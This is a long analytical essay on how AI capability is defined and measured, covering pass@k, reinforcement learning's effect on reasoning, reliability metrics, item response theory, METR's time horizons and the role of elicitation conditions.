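*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes a measure that makes the required success rate explicit. Cover@τ is the share of tasks on which a model's success rate is at least τ. Model A scores 50% at every τ above zero, while Model B scores 100% for τ up to 50% and zero above that. The paper describes low values of τ as showing the breadth of a model's capabilities and high values as showing their depth. These terms seem better than "capability" and "reliability" because they describe regions of a single curve.

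Pass@k describes what a user would get from k attempts and a perfect way of picking out a correct one, so the capability it measures belongs to the model and the checker together. In the Olympiad test, MathArena had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 32 solutions to each problem and choose among them itself. If it sometimes chose a flawed proof over a correct one, its pass@32 would overstate how often this procedure succeeds.

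### Whether reinforcement learning adds capabilities

A dispute about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards shows how much can depend on k. In this kind of training, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and the training makes successful outputs more likely. Scores usually rise, but researchers disagree about whether the model has learned to solve new problems or now succeeds more often on problems it could already solve.

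*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, across several model families, training algorithms, and benchmarks in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better when k was small, such as 1, but the base models did better when k was large. The base models could already produce the trained models' lines of reasoning. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model limits what this training can achieve. Distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher model's outputs, could go beyond that limit.

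The curves can cross even in a simple case. Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving each task on each attempt. After training, it always solves 60% of the tasks and never solves the others. The trained model leads by 60% to 10% at k = 1 and by 60% to 57% at k = 8, but the base model is ahead at k = 9 and reaches 99.9% by k = 64. Whether training added or removed capabilities depends on the threshold. The share of tasks that the model can do rose from zero to 60% if "can" requires success in half of all attempts, but fell from 100% to 60% if one success in twenty is enough.

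Large values of k also give more credit for guessing. The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would have a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. A base model that does well at k = 1,024 may have reached some of its correct answers through faulty reasoning, and checking only the final number would not reveal this.

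Later papers differ on what counts as capability. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) uses the change in pass@256 to measure whether training has expanded or shrunk what a model can do, and argues that a method that raises pass@1 but lowers pass@256 has not solved the problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disagrees with Yue and colleagues in its title.

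*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) divides the gain in pass@1 into finishing (the model completes more of its answers within the token limit), reliability (it is right more often when it finishes) and reach (it solves problems that the base model never solved in k samples). Its title says that training "rarely" extends reach. Finishing is worth separating from the other two because a model that runs out of tokens may be able to solve the problem with a higher limit. The paper also uses a stricter version of reach, which counts a problem only if the trained model solves it in at least half of its samples. Under this version, the base model "cannot" solve a problem if it never succeeds, while the trained model "can" only if it succeeds at least half the time, and many problems will meet neither condition.

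In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) suspected that agents might differ from models that answer in one go. A question such as "What is the nationality of the director of Film X?" needs two searches, and the agent cannot write the second until it has read the results of the first. If it may search only once, more attempts will not help. They therefore introduced PASS@(k,T), the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt allows up to T rounds of tool interaction. The number of rounds is a background condition, so the measure specifies both a choice about reliability (k) and one about elicitation (T).

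The experiment compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, with two versions of it trained on the same 200 questions. One version learned by reinforcement from its own attempts, and the other learned to imitate expert solutions. Each of the three models made 64 attempts at each of 300 test problems. A hundred were mathematics problems without tools, which served as a control because the training had included no mathematics. Another hundred needed two independent searches, and the last hundred needed two searches in sequence.

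On the sequential questions, the base model scored slightly higher at k = 1, with 36.3% against 33.5% for the model trained with reinforcement learning. The trained model overtook it near k = 4 and led by 81% to 77% at k = 64. Yue and colleagues found the reverse. Zhai and colleagues conclude that the trained model lost a little single-attempt reliability in exchange for new capabilities.

The evidence for new capabilities is weak. The trained model solved five sequential questions that the base model never solved, and the reverse happened once. If each of those six questions were equally likely to favor either model, a split at least this uneven would happen about 22% of the time. In the control, each model also solved three mathematics problems that the other never did, although the training had nothing to do with mathematics. The contrast with imitation is stronger. The model trained by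 reinforcement solved nine sequential questions that the imitating model did not, and the reverse happened only once.

Zhai and colleagues' test also doesn't match their definition. They define training as expanding capability if the trained model solves a problem that the base model could not solve with any number of attempts. Their test allows 64 attempts, and a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem will fail all 64 more than half the time. They explain the gain as training shifting probability towards strategies that the base model already used, some of them only rarely. If one of those strategies works, the base model would have solved the problem given enough attempts, so by their definition training did not expand its capability. The study can support only the claim that training raised the success rate on a few problems from below roughly one in 64 to above it.

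Milletarì and Kundu compared a base model, Qwen-3.8-27B, with a version trained with reinforcement learning. They tested both on about 500 tasks for tool-using agents in five business settings, including retail and banking support. The trained model's mean success rate was higher in all five settings, by 3.9 to 14.5 percentage points. The difference in pass@k was no longer statistically significant at k = 5 and had almost vanished at k = 20, while pass^k improved more noticeably. Zhai and colleagues also studied tool-using agents, so tool use alone cannot explain why their result was different.

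| Study | Few attempts | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | Trained models lead | Base models lead |
| Zhai and colleagues, sequential questions | Base model leads, 36.3% to 33.5% (k = 1) | Trained model leads, 81% to 77% (k = 64) |
| Milletarì and Kundu | Trained model leads in all five settings (k = 1) | No significant difference (k = 5 and k = 20) |

This disagreement is partly factual, since the studies used different models and tasks and their curves have different shapes. But even with the same curves, a researcher who judges capability at small k and another who judges it at large k can disagree about which of two models is more capable. Milletarì and Kundu warn that pass@k describes repeated sampling from the present model, and neither predicts nor limits what that model could do after further training. This applies even to a base model's score at very large k.

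### Reliability as something separate from capability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, take reliability to be much more than a success rate. Drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures are dangerous, they divide it into four dimensions with twelve metrics:

- Consistency covers whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar steps and use similar resources.
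- Robustness covers how well the system copes with tool failures, changes in data formats and rewordings of the instructions.
- Predictability covers whether the system's stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety covers how often the system breaks rules and how serious the consequences are.

The study tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve web browsing and files. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the study used 26 of its airline tasks because an earlier check had found errors in the other 24. Each model attempted every task five times. The models also attempted the tasks with five rewordings of the instructions and with deliberate tool failures.

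Accuracy rose considerably over those two years, but overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and almost not at all on GAIA. Models handled tool failures well, but many still did worse after a harmless rewording. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success, improved noticeably. Outcome consistency remained low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

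According to Rabanser and colleagues, none of the four dimensions depends on "raw capability", since a strong system may behave erratically and a weaker one may be dependable within its limits. If this were fully true, it would support defining capability without reference to reliability. However, they measure capability mainly by accuracy, the mean success rate. A system that solves a task in three runs out of five gets 60%, so its inconsistency already lowers its "raw" capability. Elsewhere they describe agents that can solve a task but often fail to, and point to the gap between pass@k and pass^k. There, being able to solve a task means succeeding at least once, which is a different threshold.

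The formula for consistency of outcome makes the relationship clearer. For each task it is:

(2p − 1)²

The evaluator then averages this score over all tasks. The score is 1 for a task on which the system always succeeds or always fails, and 0 for a task on which it succeeds half the time. Model A therefore averages 1 and Model B averages 0, although both have an accuracy of 50%. This fairly illustrates what Rabanser and colleagues mean by independence. But on any single task, p completely determines consistency. Across a benchmark, accuracy still limits how low consistency can be, because the average of the squares can't be less than the square of the average. At 95% accuracy, consistency must be at least 0.81.

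The formula also gives high scores to consistent failure. If a model's success rate on every task rises from 10% to 50%, its score falls from 0.64 to 0, although no user would call it less dependable. This may partly explain why small models did so well. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task, but a small model that fails most tasks every time would also score highly.

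To measure robustness, they divide accuracy under changed conditions by accuracy under the original ones. If a model's accuracy falls from 50% to 40% when the instructions are reworded, it scores 0.8. They therefore count accuracy with the benchmark's original wording as capability and the loss from rewording as unreliability. If the benchmark's writers had chosen one of the rewordings first, the same model would have had a different "raw" capability.

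The claim of independence is much more convincing for predictability and safety. We can know how often an agent succeeds without knowing whether it can recognise its own mistakes, or whether its failures are spelling errors or deleted databases. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their way of separating reliability from capability is a subjective design choice. Their results are a good reason to report more than accuracy, but they don't show that capability is independent of reliability, because their measure of capability is itself a success rate.

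### What counts as one success

A success rate also depends on what counts as success. Epoch AI, a research group that studies progress in AI, tests models on tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and grades their work by the standards it applies to its employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in the November 2026 results, none of the six models tested met the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark performance.

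Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best models averaged 65% in the previous round, which had 11 tasks. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this is the share of grading criteria the work satisfied, and that all of the work would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a human employee had submitted it. The models therefore succeeded about two-thirds of the time if satisfying one criterion counts as a success, but never if a success is a piece of work that Epoch could use as it stands. Both figures describe the same outputs, so the difference between them doesn't come from extra attempts.

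In one of the failures in that round, GPT-6 Astra misjudged other models' capability. It ran an experiment on them but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a major finding about what those models could do.

Raghavendra and colleagues found a similar effect in programming. In their refactoring tasks, an agent has to reorganise code without changing what it does. Every model they compared would have succeeded 60–80% of the time if the software only had to keep passing its tests. Success rates were far lower when the code also had to be maintainable, with the obsolete parts removed. Both conditions are reasonable, so a claim that a model "can refactor code" could refer to either.

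### Reasons for a low threshold

A low threshold makes sense when one success can do serious harm, as with a leaked password. If a model reveals the password in one response out of a thousand, someone who sends 3,000 requests has a 95% chance of getting it and can confirm it at once by logging in. For this purpose, the model counts as capable of leaking the password, and describing the risk as a mean success rate of 0.1% would be falsely reassuring.

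The threshold should still depend on how many attempts people could make, since nobody will send a trillion requests. It should also depend on whether an attacker can tell which attempt succeeded. Someone with a thousand recipes for a poison, of which one works, may have no safe or affordable way to find out which one. A higher threshold would then be reasonable, unless the attacker is already an expert.

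A low threshold can also be justified for useful work if the outputs are easy to check. Formal proofs are the clearest case, since a computer can verify them in full. El Filali and Bedar recommend pass@k for writing code and generating ideas, where a person can pick the best of several outputs. Suppose each attempt costs $2, including the check, and succeeds with probability p, and a correct solution is worth $200. One success takes 1/p attempts on average and costs $2/p, so the system is worth using whenever p is above 1%.

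This reasoning holds only if retries are possible. An agent that has sent a refund to the wrong customer cannot simply try again, and Milletarì and Kundu point out that repeating a long task may take too much time and computing power. A high pass@k has little practical value in such cases.

### Reasons for a high threshold

When nobody checks the output, every failure has consequences. If a correctly handled refund saves a company $5 and a mistaken one costs it $95, automation pays only when:

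5p > 95(1 − p)

Handling refunds without human approval requires a success rate above 95%. A system that handles only 90% of cases correctly would lose the company money, though it might be very helpful to an employee who approves each refund first.

Rabanser and colleagues recommend stricter reliability requirements for agents with more autonomy. They note that coding assistants became popular despite their mistakes because programmers review the code. An agent that handles 90% of requests correctly will get through ten randomly chosen requests without an error about 35% of the time. If its failures follow no pattern, its users cannot tell which requests to handle themselves.

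Epoch's experience with charts falls between these two situations. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from their test because Claude Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. That success rate is enough when a colleague sees the chart before publication, but it would not be enough for a system that published charts by itself.

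The required success rate therefore depends on the use, and the same model may count as capable for one use but not for another. If a model writes a working cyberattack in 2% of attempts, a safety team can correctly report that it is capable of doing so, while a company looking for an unsupervised security tester can correctly decide that it isn't. They contradict each other only if neither states the success rate it requires.

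Someone who wants capability to be a property of the system alone could leave the threshold out and define a model's capability as the full set of its success rates on different tasks. Each user would then apply their own threshold to decide whether the model "can" do a task. This is probably the best way to separate what is true of the model from what people need from it. But the definition still depends on reliability, because it consists of success rates, each of which holds only under stated conditions.

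## Scoring capability against task difficulty

A full list of success rates would be endless, and it would not cover untested tasks. Psychologists who test people describe ability more compactly, as a latent quantity, which they cannot observe directly but infer from a pattern of right and wrong answers. The resulting number has no pass mark, so if an AI system's capability is a quantity of this kind, its definition may not need a success threshold.

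### Test scores and latent ability

The formula φ = θ + ε, which treats an observed score as a true score plus random error, comes from classical test theory and dates from the early twentieth century. In practice, evaluators apply the theory by averaging, reporting the share of questions a model gets right. Jo and Wilson point out that nearly all AI evaluations work this way and so treat every question as equally informative. The theory still depends on reliability, because the true score on a question is the success rate over endless repetitions.

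An average score also depends on the mix of questions. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) use the example of a high jumper in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*. We learn little from her clearing 85% of her attempts unless we know how high the bar was, but if we know that she can clear two metres, we can predict that she will fail at three.

Item response theory makes this kind of prediction possible by putting questions and test-takers on the same scale. Each question has a difficulty *b*, each test-taker has an ability θ, and the probability of a right answer is:

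P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The slope *a* controls how sharply the chance of success falls as questions get harder. Suppose a model's ability θ and the slope are both 1. On a question of difficulty b = 1, the exponent is zero, so the model has a 50% chance of success. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, so θ − b must equal ln 4, or about 1.39, which puts the difficulty at −0.39. The model has a 95% chance at difficulty −1.94 and a 12% chance at difficulty 3.

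Evaluators usually estimate abilities and difficulties together, from many models' answers to many questions. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, so Jo and Wilson fix them by assuming that the abilities have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

### Whether ability escapes reliability

The formula contains no success threshold. By convention, a model's ability equals the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. We could add 1.39 to every difficulty and adjust the formula to match, so that ability equals the difficulty at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. Every prediction would stay the same. If all the models' curves have the same slope, a model with higher ability has a higher success rate at every difficulty, so an evaluator who requires 50% success and another who requires 99% will rank the models in the same order. This is an advantage over pass@k, where the choice of k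 can reverse a ranking.

But the ability parameter has no meaning apart from the success probabilities. An ability of 1 means that a model succeeds 50% of the time at difficulty 1, 80% of the time at −0.39, and so on along the curve. Item response theory therefore removes the threshold from the definition but keeps the reliability, because it replaces one required success rate with a success rate for every difficulty.

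The rankings also stop agreeing if some models have steeper curves than others. Suppose Model C has an ability of 1 and a slope of 0.5, while Model D has an ability of 0.5 and a slope of 2. C is more capable if we compare the difficulty at which each model succeeds half the time. But C reaches 80% only on questions of difficulty −1.77 or easier, while D reaches it at −0.19, so D is the better choice for anyone who needs 80% success.

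Ability could be defined without a success rate if the curve were infinitely steep, because the model would then complete every task below its ability and none above it. The high jumper in Prunty and colleagues' comparison is like this, but they acknowledge that the analogy is simplistic, and real athletes sometimes knock off a bar they usually clear. A model that solves every task half the time, like Model B in the previous section, is the opposite extreme. Its curve is a flat line at 50%, so no single point on the difficulty scale represents its ability.

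### METR's time horizon

A minister or a company director would not know what an ability of 1 means, so METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures AI systems against the time that people need for the same work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's 50% time horizon, which is the time a human expert needs for tasks that METR predicts the system has a 50% chance of completing. It does not measure how long the system itself works.

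Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, show that this is item response theory with human time in place of difficulty. METR's suite of 228 tasks consists mainly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks METR pays professionals to attempt the work and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of them it had too few valid times and used an expert's figure. It then fits a curve of this form:

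ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here *p* is the probability of success, *t* is the human time, α reflects the system's ability, and β is the slope per doubling of task length. To find a horizon, we choose a success rate and solve for *t*. Dividing the 80% horizon by the 50% horizon makes α cancel:

t₈₀ / t₅₀ = 2^(−ln 4 / β)

For any system with a slope of 0.6, the exponent is −1.386/0.6, or −2.31, so the 80% horizon is about a fifth (0.20) of the 50% horizon, however capable the system is.

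METR's published figures are close to this. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports METR's 50% horizon for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon as 25 minutes, a ratio of 0.18. For Claude Mythos in May 2026, Blockchain News gives an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. A slope of 0.6 would put its 50% horizon at about 15 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with the task suite METR was then using.

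METR published its latest update on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in their title that "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly" and "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The 2025 paper found a doubling time of about seven months.

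If a model has a 50% horizon of 40 hours, or one working week, and the slope of its curve is 0.6, its 80% horizon is about 8 hours and its 99% horizon is about 12 minutes. The same curve could therefore be used to report that the model can do a week's work, a day's work or a 12-minute task. The 99% figure is an unreliable extrapolation. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

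The 50% figure is an average across tasks, and a system's chance of success on each one can be far from even. When METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it found that GPT-5 always solved about a third of them, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across all the systems and tasks, Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs on the same task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, while a standard curve with independent runs would predict about 60%. Much of the uncertainty at the horizon is therefore about which tasks a system can do, and the time a task takes humans evidently doesn't capture everything that makes it hard for an AI system.

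The horizon also depends on elicitation. Before the main test, METR tries each model on a small separate set of tasks, chooses a scaffold, and fixes failures that it considers spurious. It then runs the model six times on each task, with limits on tokens and time. A horizon therefore describes a model in the particular setup METR gave it. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) tested Astra without letting it write out its reasoning and put its 50% horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The tasks also differed from METR's, so the gap between this figure and a working week has more than one cause, but both figures are called a "50% time horizon".

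METR adds that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work. They are self-contained and a program can check the results, whereas real projects depend on earlier conversations and on knowing the code. A two-hour task is one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours, and someone familiar with the project might need less.

The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts would raise them by 28–47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. METR's data are therefore better evidence of how fast capability is growing than of how many hours of work any one model can do.

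### Equal scores and unequal abilities

In their paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Jo and Wilson set out five theories of capability, all of which come from the testing of people:

- Classical test theory identifies capability with an average score.
- Item response theory places it on a scale of difficulty.
- Cognitive diagnostic models describe it as a set of skills that a test-taker has or lacks, and specify which skills each question needs.
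- Bayesian network skill models also use skills, but allow the mastery of one to depend on another.
- Response time models add how quickly the test-taker answers.

Response times transfer badly to AI, because a delay may come from the hardware or the network. Jo and Wilson suggest that the amount of reasoning a model does before answering might be a better measure.

They applied the other four theories to seven small open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The models did eight tasks, such as finding a rhyme and choosing which of two statements is sarcastic. Average scores and item response theory mostly ranked the models in the same order. But one Qwen model was equally accurate at recognising sarcasm and at deciding whether any of five words belonged to a category, and its inferred ability was lower for sarcasm because the category questions were harder.

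The difficulties come from the same seven models' answers, so a question counts as "harder" if the other models tended to get it wrong. Replacing the other six models with stronger ones could lower the Qwen model's inferred ability even if its answers stayed the same.

Two models can also get the same score on the same test and have different abilities. Suppose a test has ten questions of difficulty 0, five with a slope of 2 and five with a slope of 0.5. Model E correctly answers four of the steep questions and one of the shallow ones, while Model F correctly answers one steep question and four shallow ones. Both score 50%, but the best-fitting ability is about 0.45 for E and −0.45 for F. A steep question separates strong models from weak ones more sharply, so a right answer to it is better evidence of ability. If all the slopes were equal, models with equal scores on the same test would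 always have equal estimated abilities.

The skill models produced different estimates of social reasoning from the same answers. Many AI models did badly at recommending films. The cognitive diagnostic model could account for this only with low social reasoning scores. The Bayesian network also included world knowledge as a skill and could attribute many of the errors to that, so its social reasoning scores were markedly higher. A social reasoning score therefore depends on which other skills the evaluator included, as well as on the AI model's answers.

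### Why the effects of prompts do not average out

The other theories share classical test theory's assumption that errors average zero. This assumption is reasonable for people, whose slips and lucky guesses tend to cancel out over a long test, but Jo and Wilson's objection about AI systems applies to all these theories.

To measure how much wording affects a model's scores, Jo and Wilson phrased each benchmark question 20 ways and compared the average score with the score on the original wording. The two differed by up to 15 percentage points. On the rhyming task, one Llama model scored below its average on the original wording, while a Qwen and a Gemma model scored above theirs. On a task about causes, smaller Qwen and Gemma models scored higher than larger ones from the same families on the original wording, but lower on the reworded questions. The differences were generally smaller for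 GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, at up to about 8 points on film recommendations and somewhat more on graduate-level science questions.

Adding more questions would not solve the problem. Benchmark writers usually give each question a single wording, and the same few people often write them all, so the wordings share a style. Suppose a model would score 60% across all natural wordings, but the benchmark's style raises its score by 10 points. With 100 questions, an evaluator might report 70%, give or take 9 points. With 10,000 questions, the margin would shrink to about 1 point, and the evaluator would be much more confident in a score that is still 10 points too high. Asking each question in many ways helps only if the rewordings resemble those people would use. Otherwise, as Jo and Wilson show, the average converges on θ + δ, where δ is the bias of the method that produced the rewordings.

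A defender of latent ability might say that an awkward wording simply makes a question harder, and that the difficulty *b* can absorb the effect. That would work if the wording affected every model equally. But the rhyming questions were harder than average for one model and easier for two others in their original form, while item response theory gives each question the same difficulty for everyone. Jo and Wilson therefore keep the effect of wording, s(xᵢ), as a separate term here too:

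φᵢ = σ(θ − bᵢ) + s(xᵢ) + εᵢ

The function σ is the logistic curve from before, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). An evaluator can define ability for a fixed wording, system prompt and sampling settings, or average over a chosen range of them. Either way, the definition of ability includes elicitation.

### Capability and propensity

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes a capability as a "latent, monotonic property". "Monotonic" means that having more of it never lowers the chance of success. A propensity differs because a model can have too much or too little of it.

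Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5. A reckless model takes the long shot and an overcautious one takes the $10, so a model needs a moderate level of risk aversion to choose correctly. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues represent this with two logistic curves multiplied together:

P = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

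Here θ is the level of the propensity, *l* and *u* are the lower and upper limits of the ideal band, and A scales the curve so that it peaks at 1. The chance of success rises as θ passes *l* and falls as it passes *u*. As *u* goes to infinity, the last factor approaches 1, leaving the ordinary capability curve. Mathematically, then, a capability is a propensity whose ideal band has no upper limit.

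Like Harding and Sharadin's test for trying, measuring propensities separately helps an evaluator avoid mistaking refusals for inability. In experiments on six model families, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues predicted performance better from capabilities and propensities together than from either alone.

Monotonicity means that success rates rise with ability, so it still refers to success rates even though it requires no particular one. It also depends on the choice of questions. If an answer key contains a common mistake, a model that knows the right answer will lose a mark that a weaker model gains by repeating the mistake. A sensible test designer would delete the question, and success would then rise with ability on that test partly because of the designer's decision.

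### Whether ability causes performance

Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, defends the idea that latent capabilities cause differences in performance. Adding a hundred tiny mazes to a maze-solving test will raise the share of mazes that a system solves. The largest maze it can reliably solve will stay the same, and so should its reported capability. On this view, capability explains success rates, so reliability would be evidence of capability and need not be part of its definition.

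One objection is that this treats an abstraction as a real thing. Burden replies that scientists do this routinely, such as when they explain a falling object by gravity. He thinks it is legitimate when people share an understanding of the concept and have evidence that their tests measure it, including successful predictions of new results. This standard is fair, and it requires anyone who claims to have found a real ability to show that it predicts performance beyond the test.

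If a test measures a single underlying ability, a system should also get a similar score whichever suitable questions an evaluator uses. Epoch AI's capabilities index combines many benchmarks using item response theory. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scores 166 on the full index and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. On the software benchmarks alone, Fable leads by 167 to 164. One possible explanation is that mathematics and software engineering draw on different abilities, each of which may be real. Prunty and colleagues make finer distinctions, measuring 18 cognitive capabilities. An evaluator who separates abilities has to decide how many there are, and the results for social reasoning show that this decision can change the score for each one.

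METR faced a similar problem when it enlarged its task suite in January 2026. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR (2026) described the result as a "slight change in the quantity being estimated". If a horizon measured an ability that exists independently of the suite, new tasks should give a better estimate of the same quantity.

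The choice of curve also affects horizon estimates. In a research note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) judged that its 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% longer, but found it hard to rule out any increase from 0% to 50%. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve. It was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks of those lengths are about equally hard for AI systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. With the new curve, some systems' 50% horizons fell outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals.

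One of Nguyen and Fithian's results supports the defenders of latent ability. When they ignored human time and plotted only the rescaled ability parameters from their own model, the values were almost identical to METR's horizons. The two statistical models thus gave nearly the same estimates of the systems' abilities and differed mainly in how they converted them into hours. Nguyen and Fithian caution that the estimates would not have matched if the relation had been further from a straight line.

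However, both models used the same software tasks, so their agreement does not show that the ability extends to other work. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR's own researchers found only a weak relation between the time tasks take humans and AI success on video-understanding tasks. Later work found the same for a broad range of economically useful tasks. Those tasks may still share a scale of difficulty for AI systems, but human time is a poor guide to it, and a horizon measured in hours of software work would poorly predict performance on them.

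## Choosing what may be done to bring the performance out

A success rate or a position on a difficulty scale describes how a system performs under the test conditions. The same is true of people, but we seldom mention the conditions when we say what a person can do, because speaker and listener usually assume the same ones.

### Fair tests for people, animals and machines

Chomsky called what a speaker knows "competence" and what the speaker produces "performance". A native speaker of English may say "I swimmed yesterday" by mistake, or get lost in a sentence with several nested clauses. Firestone, in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, attributes such failures to practical limits, such as limited memory and attention. Someone who speaks only English, by contrast, fails to understand Mandarin because they don't know the language.

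When a subject fails a test, psychologists often have to change the test to find out whether the subject lacks the capacity or failed for some other reason. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall. But when researchers showed them puppet shows, they stared longer at an object floating unsupported than at one resting on a surface. Firestone concludes that babies do know about gravity, and suggests that they may drop toys because they have poor control of their hands. Changing the test can also confirm a failure. Chimpanzees raised near people don't learn to speak English, perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers tried to teach a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which is much better evidence that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language than their failure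 to speak.

Firestone argues that comparisons between people and machines need the same care. One image-recognition network labelled a pattern of grey stripes a crossword puzzle, which seems less bizarre given that it could answer only from a fixed list of labels. When people had to choose from labels on the same list, they agreed with the network more often than chance would predict. In another case, the fair test used different images for people and networks. People's accuracy at recognising an object from a small patch of a picture collapses when the patch shrinks below a critical size. Networks seemed to lose accuracy gradually when researchers used patches selected by testing people, but their accuracy also collapsed suddenly when the patches were selected by testing networks.

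Harding and Sharadin rely on this argument when they recommend testing each model under the conditions that suit it best. They acknowledge that the makers of HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, deliberately use the same prompts for every model because they see prompting as something users do. Harding and Sharadin reply that claims about users are separate from claims about the model. The same models may rank differently under the two policies.

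Competence stays the same whatever the test, but using it to define capability without reference to elicitation requires deciding which limits are only obstacles to performance. Linguists treat a small working memory as an obstacle to understanding long sentences. Huang and Yang gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a second query in which to extend its draft. This removed a similar obstacle if the token limit is separate from the system's competence, but gave the system extra help if the limit is part of the system. Someone also has to decide when to stop changing the test. After Nim's failure, researchers could still have asked for another teacher or another chimpanzee.

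### Why we can leave the conditions out for people

Psychologists also distinguish tests of maximum performance from tests of typical performance, an idea usually credited to Lee Cronbach. An examiner can find out the most that people can do by telling them to try their best and explaining what counts as a good answer, or find out what they usually do by watching them at ordinary work or asking about their habits. A driving test measures something close to maximum performance, while an insurer's recorder in the car measures typical performance. An AI system's capability corresponds to maximum performance, and its propensity corresponds to typical performance.

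Most people need little elicitation beyond being told to do their best, and shared conventions settle the rest. Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad have four and a half hours for three problems on each of two days, and they work without calculators or notes. Anyone who knows the contest can therefore understand "she solved five of the six problems." If the same is said of a language model, the reader still doesn't know whether it wrote one draft or 32, or whether a pipeline checked its work.

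Leaving out the conditions also does less harm when we describe people's abilities, because small changes in a test rarely make a large difference to how people perform. No rewording of an Olympiad problem will enable most adults to solve it, and coaching takes years. By contrast, a change of scaffold nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3. When conditions do matter for people, we mention them. A teacher who reports that a pupil can divide 4,371 by 47 will probably say whether the pupil used a calculator, and a driving licence may state that the holder must wear glasses.

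### From rewording to fine-tuning

The table lists common elicitation methods roughly in order of how far they intervene.

| Method | What the evaluator changes | How it might do part of the task |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | The request | The new wording contains a hint |
| Worked examples | The text before the request | The examples show the method |
| More reasoning time | The limit on tokens | It adds nothing from outside |
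| Tools | The software that the model can use | A calculator does the sum |
| Repeated sampling with selection | The number of attempts and the choice among them | The person choosing knows the answer |
| Fine-tuning | The model's parameters | The training data teach the task |

How much a method intervenes is a poor guide to how much help it gives. Rewording the prompt leaves the model and the rest of its setup unchanged, yet the new wording could contain the complete answer. Allowing ten times as many tokens may use far more compute, but the model still produces every additional step itself.

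The amount of help that selection gives depends on the task. Choosing one of 32 drafts can supply at most 5 bits of information, since 2⁵ is 32, which is very little compared with the information in a proof several pages long. But a multiple-choice question with four options needs only 2 bits to answer, so someone who knows the answer and picks it from four different guesses has supplied all the information needed. If the model chooses among its own drafts, as in MathArena's Olympiad test, no information about the answer comes from outside.

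Tools can also do part of a task. A model with a calculator can multiply eight-digit numbers that it would often get wrong alone, but it still has to recognise that the problem calls for multiplication and enter the right numbers. An evaluator should probably allow the calculator when testing whether the model can manage a company's accounts, but should not allow it when testing whether the model can do arithmetic.

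### When the help does the whole task

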